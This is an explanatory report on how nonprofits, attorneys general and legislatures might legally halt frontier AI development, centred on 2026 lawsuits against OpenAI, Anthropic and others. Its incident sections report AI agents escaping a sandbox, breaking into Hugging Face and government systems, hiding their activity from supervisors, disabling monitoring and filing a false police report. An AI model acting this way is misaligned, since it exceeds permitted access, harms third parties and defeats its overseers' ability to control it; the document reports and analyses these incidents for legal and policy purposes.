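# Legal ways for a nonprofit to halt AI development it judges dangerous

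## What a nonprofit can ask for, and who can order a halt

Four American nonprofits sued five AI companies on 12 November 2026 to stop them developing more advanced AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. All five are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The plaintiffs want a halt, meaning an order, law or agreement that stops the development of models more capable than those that exist. People who favour a halt believe that such models could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping their makers' control, and they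 doubt that the companies will stop on their own.

To halt AI development it judges dangerous, a nonprofit has to persuade someone with power over the developers: a judge, a public enforcer such as a state's attorney general (the state's chief law officer), a legislature, or the people who run the companies. It has no power of its own to enter a data centre, demand a company's records or fine anyone.

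### The terms a court uses

The remedy a court could use to halt AI development is an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys one is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it until it complies. Injunctions differ mainly in how long they last. An emergency order, called a temporary restraining order in the United States, lasts for days, long enough to get both sides into court. A judge might use one to keep a demolition crew off a disputed building. A preliminary injunction lasts while the case is undecided. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, asked for something of this sort in September, when he moved to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A permanent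 injunction comes after the claimant has won. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, often seeks them. For example, the FTC (2025) joined several states' attorneys general in asking for one against what they described as a deceptive charity-fundraising scheme. Because an order that comes before trial restrains a defendant who has not yet lost, judges want to see a strong case and a harm that cannot wait.

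A claimant also needs standing, the right to bring the claim, which usually requires the claimant to have been injured. *Existential Advocacy* (2024), by the law professor John Bliss, cites the climate case *Juliana v. United States*. A federal appeals court dismissed all the claims of 21 young people in that case in 2020 because it held that a court could not redress the injury they claimed.

A claimant also needs a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles it to a remedy if it proves its facts. Danger alone is not one. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) provides one by letting courts forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices at the request of those the statute authorises to sue. The state's attorney general has that authority, which the California Attorney General's Office cited when it used the statute against a company called Illuminate Education. Standing is a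 separate requirement, and a claimant may meet only one of the two. A nonprofit that fears a future disaster often has more trouble showing the injury needed for standing than finding a rule to sue under.

An organisation that cannot sue can still file a friend-of-the-court (amicus) brief, a written argument in someone else's case that the judge may follow or ignore. The organisation does not become a party and cannot win an order. The New York nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) helped write the brief that another nonprofit, Encode, filed in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's departure from its charitable origins.

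In the United States, state courts hear most claims under state law, while federal courts hear claims under federal law and some disputes between citizens of different states. The four nonprofits filed their claims in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports on a proposed class action before a federal judge in California, in which AI users accuse the leading companies of breaking antitrust law by collaborating. The choice of court matters for standing because the federal Constitution's limits bind federal courts, while state courts follow their own rules. A defendant can sometimes move a case from state to federal court (removal), and the federal judge can send it back (remand). The parties may spend months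 on this before they argue the claims about AI.

### The routes compared

The table lists whom a nonprofit would have to persuade and what it could get. The times are rough estimates based on ordinary American litigation and lawmaking, because the AI cases are too recent to show how long they take.

| Route | Who decides | What the nonprofit must show | The most it can obtain | Usual time to a decision |
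|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suing under existing law | A judge | Standing, a cause of action, and a harm that calls for an order | An order forbidding the defendants to develop more capable models | Days for an emergency order, weeks or months for a preliminary one, years for a final judgment and appeals |
| Enlisting a public enforcer | An attorney general or agency, then a judge | No legal test; enough evidence to make the official want the case | The same order, won by a party with clearer power to sue, and often penalties | Months to years, with no deadline for the official to act |
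| Using charity and company law | The attorney general who supervises the charity, or a judge | That a developer is abandoning the purpose to which it bound itself | Conditions on how that one developer governs itself | Months to years |
| Lobbying for a statute | A legislature, and usually a governor or president | No legal test; enough votes | A ban on every developer within the jurisdiction | One legislative session at best, often several years |
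| Supporting agreed restraint | The developers | No legal test; that stopping is in their interest, or that rivals will stop too | A pause by the companies that agree, for as long as they keep to it | Days or weeks if they are willing, otherwise no end date |

So far, the AI cases do not seem to be moving quickly. Florida's September motion was still pending in mid-November. The FTC has opened an investigation of the whole industry, but such investigations can take years (Myrow 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

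The fourth column shows the maximum relief, which the four nonprofits have requested. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they asked for an order against developing or deploying any more capable system. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho expects much less from a related case, which California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November. He told Myrow that the suit could have two benefits. A judge could order the company to monitor its AI agents better and add other safeguards, or the case could produce a fuller account of what went wrong through discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Neither outcome would be a halt, and a settlement before trial could cut the disclosure short.

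An injunction binds the companies in the case and a statute binds everyone within the jurisdiction, so a laboratory abroad may escape both. An agreement among developers could in principle cover laboratories in several countries without a court order, but it could expose the developers to antitrust suits. Claimants have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they broke antitrust law by coordinating on a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

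### The events behind the 2026 filings

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its own AI had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. The intruders were agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, running software and using networks. OpenAI was testing two models at the time, one of them unreleased. According to the company's account, as summarised in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the AI escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated, and then reached Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026) reports that in a post of 26 August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that agents can now work around technical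 controls and take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI concedes the core of the story, but the best-known figures come from Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. He alleges that about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so that number is a plaintiff's account of an admission. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's public description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" makes the two easy to confuse.

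Bonta also cites other incidents, including one in June 2026 in which, he says, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. IBTimes UK adds that the data were not public. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face one, and Bonta cites the Australian intrusion in response.

Some of Bonta's strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's own research. He notes that in early October the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published a finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. That finding is more directly relevant to a halt than any single break-in because it concerns models that do not exist yet.

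After Florida's September motion, Pusateri said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI chose to pause and will decide for itself when the safeguards are good enough. A claimant can cite the pause as proof that stopping is feasible, but OpenAI can argue that it makes a judge's intervention unnecessary.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of the escape while assuring the public of strict controls. OpenAI has conceded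 none of these points. Pusateri replies that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and he denies that OpenAI stonewalled the investigation. No court had ruled on any of these claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

The four nonprofits have further to go than Bonta does. He needs to show that OpenAI's testing was unsafe and its assurances misleading. They want to stop five companies from building the next generation of models, and they argue that the danger extends to the death of everyone on earth. An intrusion into a software platform is real evidence of lost control, but it is a long way from that. To cover the distance the plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said:

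- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".
- Elon Musk said in a 2023 interview that AI could destroy human civilisation.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes from AI development.
- Anthropic, in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November 2026, wrote that the whole insurance industry together might be unable to underwrite the harm from an AI catastrophe.

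CBS News reports the remarks by Altman and Amodei, and Athrappully describes the plaintiffs' use of Musk's interview and Anthropic's filing. In the autumn of 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk also voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown, after an Anthropic employee said there was a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans".

American rules of evidence generally let a claimant use an opponent's own statements against it. The statements here are good evidence that the speakers knew of the danger and took it seriously, but much weaker evidence that a particular model will cause a particular harm. Altman was talking about AI in general, eleven years before the suit, and Amodei's 25% covers AI development as a whole, not Anthropic's next product. The securities filing is more recent and more formal, but companies have a reason to describe risks broadly, because investors may sue over a danger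 the company left out. A judge could accept all these statements as sincere and still find that nobody has shown what the next training run would do.

### The lawyers

Until recently, few lawyers worked on this problem. Bliss spent three years studying those who did. He interviewed 53 people and, over five months in 2021 and 2022, observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, which students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded in 2020. He describes it as the only legal organisation focused on existential risk, meaning events that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Bliss began as an outside observer but later joined the group's strategy discussions, and he says he broadly shares its concerns. His study is a sympathetic insider's account, so it is more useful for learning what these lawyers thought than for judging whether they were right.

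The lawyers were unsure about going to court. Their group formed a litigation team, with a Costa Rican human rights attorney, a Dutch judge and an American public-interest lawyer, but the team soon turned towards advising on legislation and regulation. Many of the lawyers came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. One participant recalled that, until very recently, the prevailing view there was that "litigation is useless, law is useless". Some worried that law relies on precedent, and that judges with little quantitative training would struggle with the probability of something that has never happened. Others thought courts might be receptive, because judges are used to protecting people who are outvoted, and future generations have no vote.

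The group's internal papers also listed reasons to sue that do not depend on winning. A case can show the public that a problem is urgent, attract funding or strengthen a movement's bargaining position, and some of these benefits can follow even from a defeat. Some plaintiffs who ask a court for a freeze may therefore not expect to get one.

LASST is more directly involved in litigation. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), a notice for a talk at Harvard, describes it as the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of AI. Impact litigation means choosing cases for their effect on people beyond the parties. Tyler Whitmer, who runs LASST, spent more than 15 years as a commercial litigator at the firm Quinn Emanuel. But LASST's own profile lists no suit in which it is the plaintiff. The work it lists consists of friend-of-the-court briefs,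 public-records requests, letters to attorneys general and close tracking of other people's cases, such as one on whether the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output.

The groups that did sue in November 2026 have a different background. Hindustan Times describes them as focused on tech accountability, and Public Citizen also campaigns on drug safety, trade and money in politics. The lawyers Bliss studied tended to fear that a broad public campaign would politicise existential risk and blur their priorities. Public Citizen announced its suit on social media the day it filed, warning that the court must intervene "before disaster strikes".

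## Asking a court to freeze development under existing law

The four nonprofits that sued in November 2026 believe existing California law is enough to stop frontier development. In a press release that Orlando Advocate reprinted, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, said he wants the court to apply that law, find the companies' practices unlawful and freeze further development. Part of the appeal is speed, because a judge who already has the power to forbid unlawful business practices need not wait for Congress or the president to act. Congress has not regulated the technology, and President Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

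The view also has some legal precedent. Public nuisance law prohibits conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or property, and judges have long applied it to dangers that no legislature had foreseen. California counties, for example, used it against the makers of lead paint without a lead-paint statute. Supporters argue that if a company knowingly exposes the public to a serious danger, it should not matter that the danger comes from a new kind of machine.

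### The November 2026 suit

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists seven legal entities that together make up the five companies. The three lawyers on its first page include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Tyler Whitmer of LASST, so the impact litigators who specialise in AI safety are now working with the tech-accountability groups.

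The plaintiffs begin with what AI agents have already done. They cite the Hugging Face break-in, which they say OpenAI discovered only days later. They also cite news reports that OpenAI's AI tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and that Anthropic's AI made a false report to the Philadelphia police and got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. They add that companies were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events.

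In these opening pages they describe no incident involving a Google, Meta or SpaceX model, and rely on warnings instead. In a 2025 paper, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks, could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has acknowledged concerns about keeping control of superhuman AI. The lack of incidents matters because a judge has to find that each defendant broke the law, so Anthropic's false tip to the police would not justify an order against Meta.

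The plaintiffs also cite employees who resigned in protest. Common Dreams names one of them, David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official who warned in October that the risks were much larger than those of a nuclear power station meltdown. Because he recently worked on safety at one of the defendants, his warning probably carries more weight than something Sam Altman said in 2015.

The plaintiffs' lawyers have overstated the law. Platkin said that it is "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are "unsafe in any respect". Selling cars is legal even though carmakers know that some of their customers will die in crashes. The plaintiffs also argue that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable or regulate itself. That is a fair complaint, but the comparison partly works against them, because they are asking a judge for a restriction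 that legislatures imposed on other industries. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it because Congress required it in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people.

### The order they want

The plaintiffs want an order that takes effect immediately and sets the limit at the defendants' "most capable current model", according to Athrappully. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that they also want a ban on further work on AI designed to improve itself continuously without human oversight. The freeze would last until the companies prove that the technology is under human control, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, which summarises an Al Jazeera report.

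If the limit is each company's own best model, the leader could keep selling the strongest model and the other four could not catch up. The word "capable" is a bigger problem, because a new model might be better at chemistry and worse at programming than the last, and a developer does not know exactly how good a model will be until it has trained it. Since disobeying an injunction is contempt, judges want the order to be clear enough that the company knows in advance what it may not do. The plaintiffs could ask for a limit on something measurable, such as the amount of computation in a training run, but that would only be a stand-in for capability.

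Phil Aroneanu, who runs the lead plaintiff, Irreplaceable Education Fund, seems aware of the difficulty. He told Al Jazeera that a suspension must define which work has to stop, how compliance will be verified and what happens to violators, and that this requires government inspections. A court has no inspectors, though under the UCL it can appoint a receiver to take charge of property on its behalf. The receiver would need access to data centres and enough expertise to judge a training run before it finished. Aroneanu also called on the new Congress to begin by passing a freeze of its own, but insisted that people need protection from the courts now.

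There is no sign in coverage up to 17 November 2026 of any later filing from either side, a hearing date or a ruling. The plaintiffs would need a preliminary injunction to get a freeze soon, but there is no sign that they have moved for one. California normally gives a defendant 30 days to respond after it receives the complaint. The companies will probably respond first with a demurrer, which argues that the plaintiffs have no claim even if all their factual allegations are true.

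### How the Unfair Competition Law borrows other laws

The UCL contains no list of the business practices it treats as unlawful. California's courts instead let a claimant borrow a rule from somewhere else and treat a breach of it as a breach of the UCL. A claim under this "unlawful" branch goes roughly as follows:

1. The claimant identifies another law, which may be federal, state or local, and civil or criminal.
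2. It proves that the defendant broke that law in the course of business.
3. The judge checks that no other law bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct.
4. A private claimant shows that it lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work.
5. The judge, sitting without a jury, decides whether to grant an injunction. A private claimant may also recover money that the defendant took from it, but not damages or civil penalties.

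The nonprofits need to be able to borrow a law through the UCL even when that law gives them no right to sue. The main authority is *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1998. The company Stop Youth Addiction accused the supermarket chain Lucky Stores and other retailers of selling cigarettes to minors. This was a crime, but the criminal statute gave private parties no right to sue over it. Lucky argued that a private company could not use the UCL to enforce a criminal statute, but the court held that the UCL itself supplied the right to sue. Lucky failed to show that the legislature had barred private suits, which would have defeated the claim.

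In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), Yanting Zhang sued her insurer under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), accusing it of mishandling her fire claim and misleading customers in its advertising. The insurer argued that she had no UCL claim because an earlier decision had barred private suits under the state's statute on unfair insurance practices. The court held that Zhang could not base her UCL claim on violations of that statute, but she could still sue over the same conduct if she relied on other laws it broke, such as the one against false advertising.

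A nonprofit can therefore borrow a statute that doesn't mention private suits, but not one that forbids them. If one borrowed law fails for this reason, the nonprofit can try another that covers the same facts, which is a good reason to rely on several. Athrappully reports that the nonprofits invoke California's policies of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating a public nuisance, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access.

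The word "policies" suggests that the nonprofits may be relying on the "unfair" branch of the UCL as well, or instead. A practice can be unfair without breaking any particular law. California's appeal courts disagree about the test in consumer cases. Some ask whether the practice offends a policy tied to a specific legal provision, while others weigh its harm to the public against its usefulness. The unfair branch helps the nonprofits when they cannot prove every element of a violation, but it also makes it easier for the judge to decide that a freeze is a matter for the legislature.

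### Public nuisance

Public nuisance is the broadest of the three and the only one that could plausibly support a halt. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that is injurious to health or obstructs the free use of property. It becomes a public nuisance when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. A claimant must also show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant's conduct was a substantial cause of it. A judge decides whether the interference is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct.

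The nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. The break-ins fit the second allegation fairly well. The first depends mostly on harm that has not happened, and a court may not act on that. Weighing the harm against the social value of the companies' conduct could also go badly for the nonprofits. According to IBTimes UK, Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI asks a judge to weigh harm against the social value of unsafe testing. Unsafe testing has very little social value, but the nonprofits attack the development of better models in general. The companies can therefore set medicine, science and economic growth against the risk, and Zuckerberg wrote in August that AI would bring more people "prosperity, health, and freedom".

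The lead-paint case, *People v. ConAgra*, is probably the nonprofits' best precedent for using a company's knowledge of a danger against it. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Frontier developers have talked about their products' dangers far more openly than the paint companies did. But the paint was already on the walls of people's houses, and the companies had to pay for dealing with the hazard. The case took 19 years, from the first complaint in 2000 to a settlement in 2019.

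Another obstacle may explain why the nonprofits are suing only under the UCL, while Bonta brought separate claims under the UCL and for public nuisance. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. A nonprofit that fears the same catastrophe as everyone else has trouble meeting that condition. The UCL might let it avoid this problem by borrowing nuisance law instead of suing under it.

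The companies can reply that "but not otherwise" is the kind of bar that stopped Zhang from borrowing the insurance statute. But public nuisance is also a misdemeanour under California's Penal Code, so the nonprofits can reasonably answer that they could borrow the criminal provision, as Stop Youth Addiction borrowed the one on cigarettes. No court has yet decided whether that works against an AI developer.

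### Unauthorised access and the autonomy defence

Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer system without permission, and lets the system's owner sue if it suffers a loss. Hugging Face could sue under the section, but the nonprofits could not, because nobody is reported to have hacked their systems. Under *Lucky Stores*, the nonprofits may still be able to base a UCL claim on a violation of section 502, because the owner's right to sue does not clearly bar others from using the UCL.

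It is harder to establish who acted "knowingly". An agent broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI says no human directed it. A company that tells an employee to break into a rival's server clearly acts knowingly, but one that runs a badly isolated test and learns about the break-in days later may only have been careless.

The nonprofits hope that AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, will help here. Under this law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a claimant may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Before AB 316, a developer might have tried to escape liability by comparing its AI agent to an independent contractor, or to a stranger whose unexpected crime breaks the causal link between a careless act and the damage.

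AB 316 removes only one defence. It creates no cause of action, and a defendant can still offer evidence about causation, about whether it could have foreseen the harm, and about other people's fault. Section 502 also still requires knowledge, so if the nonprofits have to prove that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's servers, they will need evidence of that. They would do better to argue that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping and kept running them, an argument that gets stronger with each incident after the first.

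The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", which fits a suit by Hugging Face or a hacked government agency. But the nonprofits' own injury is the diversion of their resources, and OpenAI could argue that its AI did not cause that, autonomously or otherwise, because the nonprofits chose how to spend their money.

Even a complete win on a computer-access claim would more likely lead to a narrow order than a freeze. A judge who finds that a company let its agents break into other people's systems can order it to isolate its tests properly, or to stop running agents with network access until it does. The same finding probably would not justify stopping the company from training a more capable model inside a sealed environment.

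### California's policy on frontier AI

The natural source for the third policy is SB 53, a 2025 statute that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The nonprofits can argue that the state has officially recognised catastrophic risk from frontier models, so a judge doesn't have to decide from scratch whether to take that risk seriously.

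SB 53 is the weakest of the three laws to borrow. Only the attorney general can sue for its civil penalties. The companies will argue that this bars private enforcement, and the nonprofits can answer that it covers only penalties, which they do not seek. Even if the nonprofits win that point, they would still have to show a breach, and a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing the right documents and still train any model it chooses.

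The companies may also argue that the legislature has permitted the development the nonprofits want to stop. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that the UCL cannot forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted, but that failing to prohibit something is different from permitting it. SB 53 regulates companies that build frontier models but does not give them permission to build, so this defence looks weaker than the simpler one that they have complied with SB 53.

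### Is it already a crime?

Another argument for using existing law is that a developer that cannot reliably control its models is committing the crime of reckless endangerment, like a builder who knowingly puts up an unsound bridge. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, a person commits this crime by recklessly doing something that "places or may place" someone else in danger of death or serious injury. Someone who fires a gun towards a crowd can be guilty even if nobody is hit. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a chief executive who puts the chance of disaster at 25% and carries on is at least conscious of the risk.

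That argument may be persuasive and still fail in court. Judges and prosecutors know that bullets and bad bridges kill because both have done so many times. No frontier model has escaped and killed a large number of people, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that training one is similar enough to the familiar cases. Deaths already blamed on chatbots would help only a little, since a chatbot that encourages a suicide is a different danger from a model that escapes control. The developers would also argue that their risk is justified because the benefits are large and a rival would build the same thing anyway.

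A nonprofit in the United States generally cannot prosecute anyone. It also cannot easily sue over reckless endangerment under the UCL, because California has no general crime of that kind, only particular ones such as reckless driving. In Canada, a private citizen can start a prosecution, and the Criminal Code punishes anyone who endangers the public's lives or safety through an unlawful act or by failing in a legal duty. However, the Crown can take over the case and end it, and the companies in the November suit are American.

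### Earlier suits that asked for a pause

Private claimants had asked courts for something similar, with much weaker evidence. In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in California in *P.M. v. OpenAI*. They said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal information taken from the internet without consent, and they asked the court to freeze commercial access and development until OpenAI had added safeguards. They dropped the case that September. Other plaintiffs brought a very similar complaint, which Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed in May 2024 with permission to try again. He objected to its length and to policy grievances that he thought unsuitable for a federal court.

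In February 2024, a Florida woman sued OpenAI in California to pause further commercial deployment until the company added measures to stop its technology "from surpassing human intelligence and harming others", according to Daily Dot. Her lawyers also warned about autonomous "slaughterbots" and sought compensation for people whose data OpenAI had used. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, skimmed the complaint and called it well thought through. The suit did not produce a pause. The plaintiff in a later case, *Hunt v. OpenAI*, also made his argument to the public in a Scientific American article, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

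These claimants mostly asked for remedies that did not match their complaints. If a company takes someone's data, a judge can order it to pay for the data or delete it, but preventing superhuman intelligence does not make up for the taking. The November 2026 plaintiffs are asking for a remedy closer to their complaint. They say the companies cannot control their models, and they want the companies to stop making models that would be harder to control. They can also cite a year of break-ins, evidence that nobody had in 2023.

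### What a suit can gain without a freeze

The nonprofits may obtain useful documents well before a judge decides whether to halt development. In a California state court, a claimant can start requesting documents about ten days after serving the defendant. A demurrer does not automatically suspend those requests, although the judge may suspend them. The most valuable documents would probably be the companies' internal incident logs and their forecasts of what their next models will be able to do. If a company's own staff predicted that the next model would escape its tests, that would be better evidence for a freeze than anything its chief executive said in an interview.

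The public might not see any of the documents that the parties exchange. Companies routinely obtain protective orders for trade secrets, and documents that are merely exchanged do not enter the public court file. A settlement can change that if the claimants insist. In 1998 the state of Minnesota and a nonprofit health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, settled their case against the tobacco companies on terms that opened to the public millions of pages of internal documents, which researchers still use. The claimants got those terms after years of litigation and a trial that had almost reached the jury, and an AI company with a strong legal defence would have less reason to agree to them.

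A settlement could also contain promises that a judge would hesitate to impose, such as outside testing before each large training run or stopping when a model fails a particular test. If the judge enters the terms as a court order, breaking them is contempt. California judges can award lawyers' fees to a claimant whose suit benefits the public, sometimes even when the defendant changes its conduct before judgment. A company that expects to change anyway may therefore prefer to settle early.

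If the case goes to judgment, the judge can grant part of what the nonprofits want, most obviously the ban on self-improving AI without human oversight. That ban is narrower than the general freeze, and a company could comply by keeping people in charge of the work. Bonta's request is narrower still. He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, the Associated Press reported. He does not have to prove that every more capable model is a public danger. Unlike the nonprofits, he also does not have to show that he lost money or property.

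## Bringing in attorneys general and regulators

There is a good argument for leaving the lawsuit to public officials, because an attorney general can sue without showing an injury to himself or herself. Public officials can also demand documents before suing, whereas a nonprofit usually has to sue before it can request them.

Florida has used these powers heavily. In the spring of 2026, its prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading the chat logs between ChatGPT and the man accused of a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. They wanted OpenAI's organisational charts for three separate dates and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). In June, 42 state attorneys general sent OpenAI subpoenas, which are legally binding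 demands for evidence (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A nonprofit could have asked for the same records, but OpenAI would have been free to ignore the request.

People who favour this route think a nonprofit should gather evidence of the danger, explain it, work out which law a company may have broken, and let attorneys general or regulators sue. Nonprofit research has already reached a court this way. When Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an injunction, he cited a news report on research by a nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Its researchers had posed as 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT's advice to teenagers, and concluded that there were "no guardrails".

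But the nonprofit loses control of the case. The official decides what to sue over, what to ask for and when to settle, and an elected official has good reason to choose harms that voters already worry about. Most of the state suits against OpenAI are mainly about children and chatbots, and only a small part of what they request concerns future models.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. Its ten counts, all under Florida law, include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and violations of the state's consumer-protection statute, the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act.

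Much of the evidence contrasts OpenAI's advertising with what ChatGPT does. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and promoted it for managing health care and running a 2,000-acre farm. Florida cites a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. The state alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and has helped mass shooters, and that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety evaluation to a week so that it could release the model before a Google launch. In response to the criminal investigation, OpenAI said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

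In its count on defective design, Florida argues that a product is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI's own leaders include human extinction among the dangers. But the product at issue is ChatGPT as people in Florida use it, not a future model. Florida turns next to what it calls the more immediate danger, advice about self-harm and violence.

In June, Florida asked for the following:

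- a finding that the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance
- a permanent ban on the practices that break Florida law, including misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks
- a permanent ban on collecting data from children under 13 without notice to their parents and verifiable consent
- damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation

None of these would limit the development of new models, though the penalties could be large. In a similar case against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations and set a penalty of $375 million, and the state later won another $567 million to deal with the nuisance. Florida's maximum penalty per violation is twice New Mexico's. But OpenAI, which Florida itself says is worth more than $850 billion, could pay a penalty of that size and continue training.

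### Florida's request to stop new models

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, and a federal judge sent it back in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists six things that he wants OpenAI to stop doing while the case continues:

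1. developing new AI models without independent, third-party safeguards and approval
2. offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
3. collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent and robust age checks
4. marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate (OpenAI would also have to warn users of the risks each time they log in)
5. letting ChatGPT present itself as having feelings, consciousness or the capacity to think, including by speaking in the first person
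6. prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

Only the first would halt anything, and OpenAI could still build more capable models if an outsider approved them. No American agency licenses AI models, so the judge would have to decide who that outsider is and what tests a model has to pass. A nonprofit that knows how to test models could help by reviewing them or by advising the state on what to require.

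Uthmeier's evidence for the first order is much stronger than anything in the June complaint, because by September OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents. He presents the Hugging Face attack as the result of months of poor supervision. From May, OpenAI's agents used an internal program called Artifactory to send each other messages, and eventually to reach the internet. Their traffic crashed a system, and OpenAI patched the weakness they had used. On 8 July it started a new group of agents, which soon rediscovered the method and found ways to change what their human supervisors could see. Uthmeier says that more than 500 agents then attacked Hugging Face (Bonta later alleged about 700), and that another group went on to hack OpenAI itself and gained full administrator access.

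Two other incidents suggest that OpenAI can be slow to find out what its agents have done. In May, the agents disrupted RubyGems, an online service for software developers, and no one connected the attack to OpenAI until September. The company learned in August about the June intrusion into the Australian government website. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a routine inbox and without alerting senior officials.

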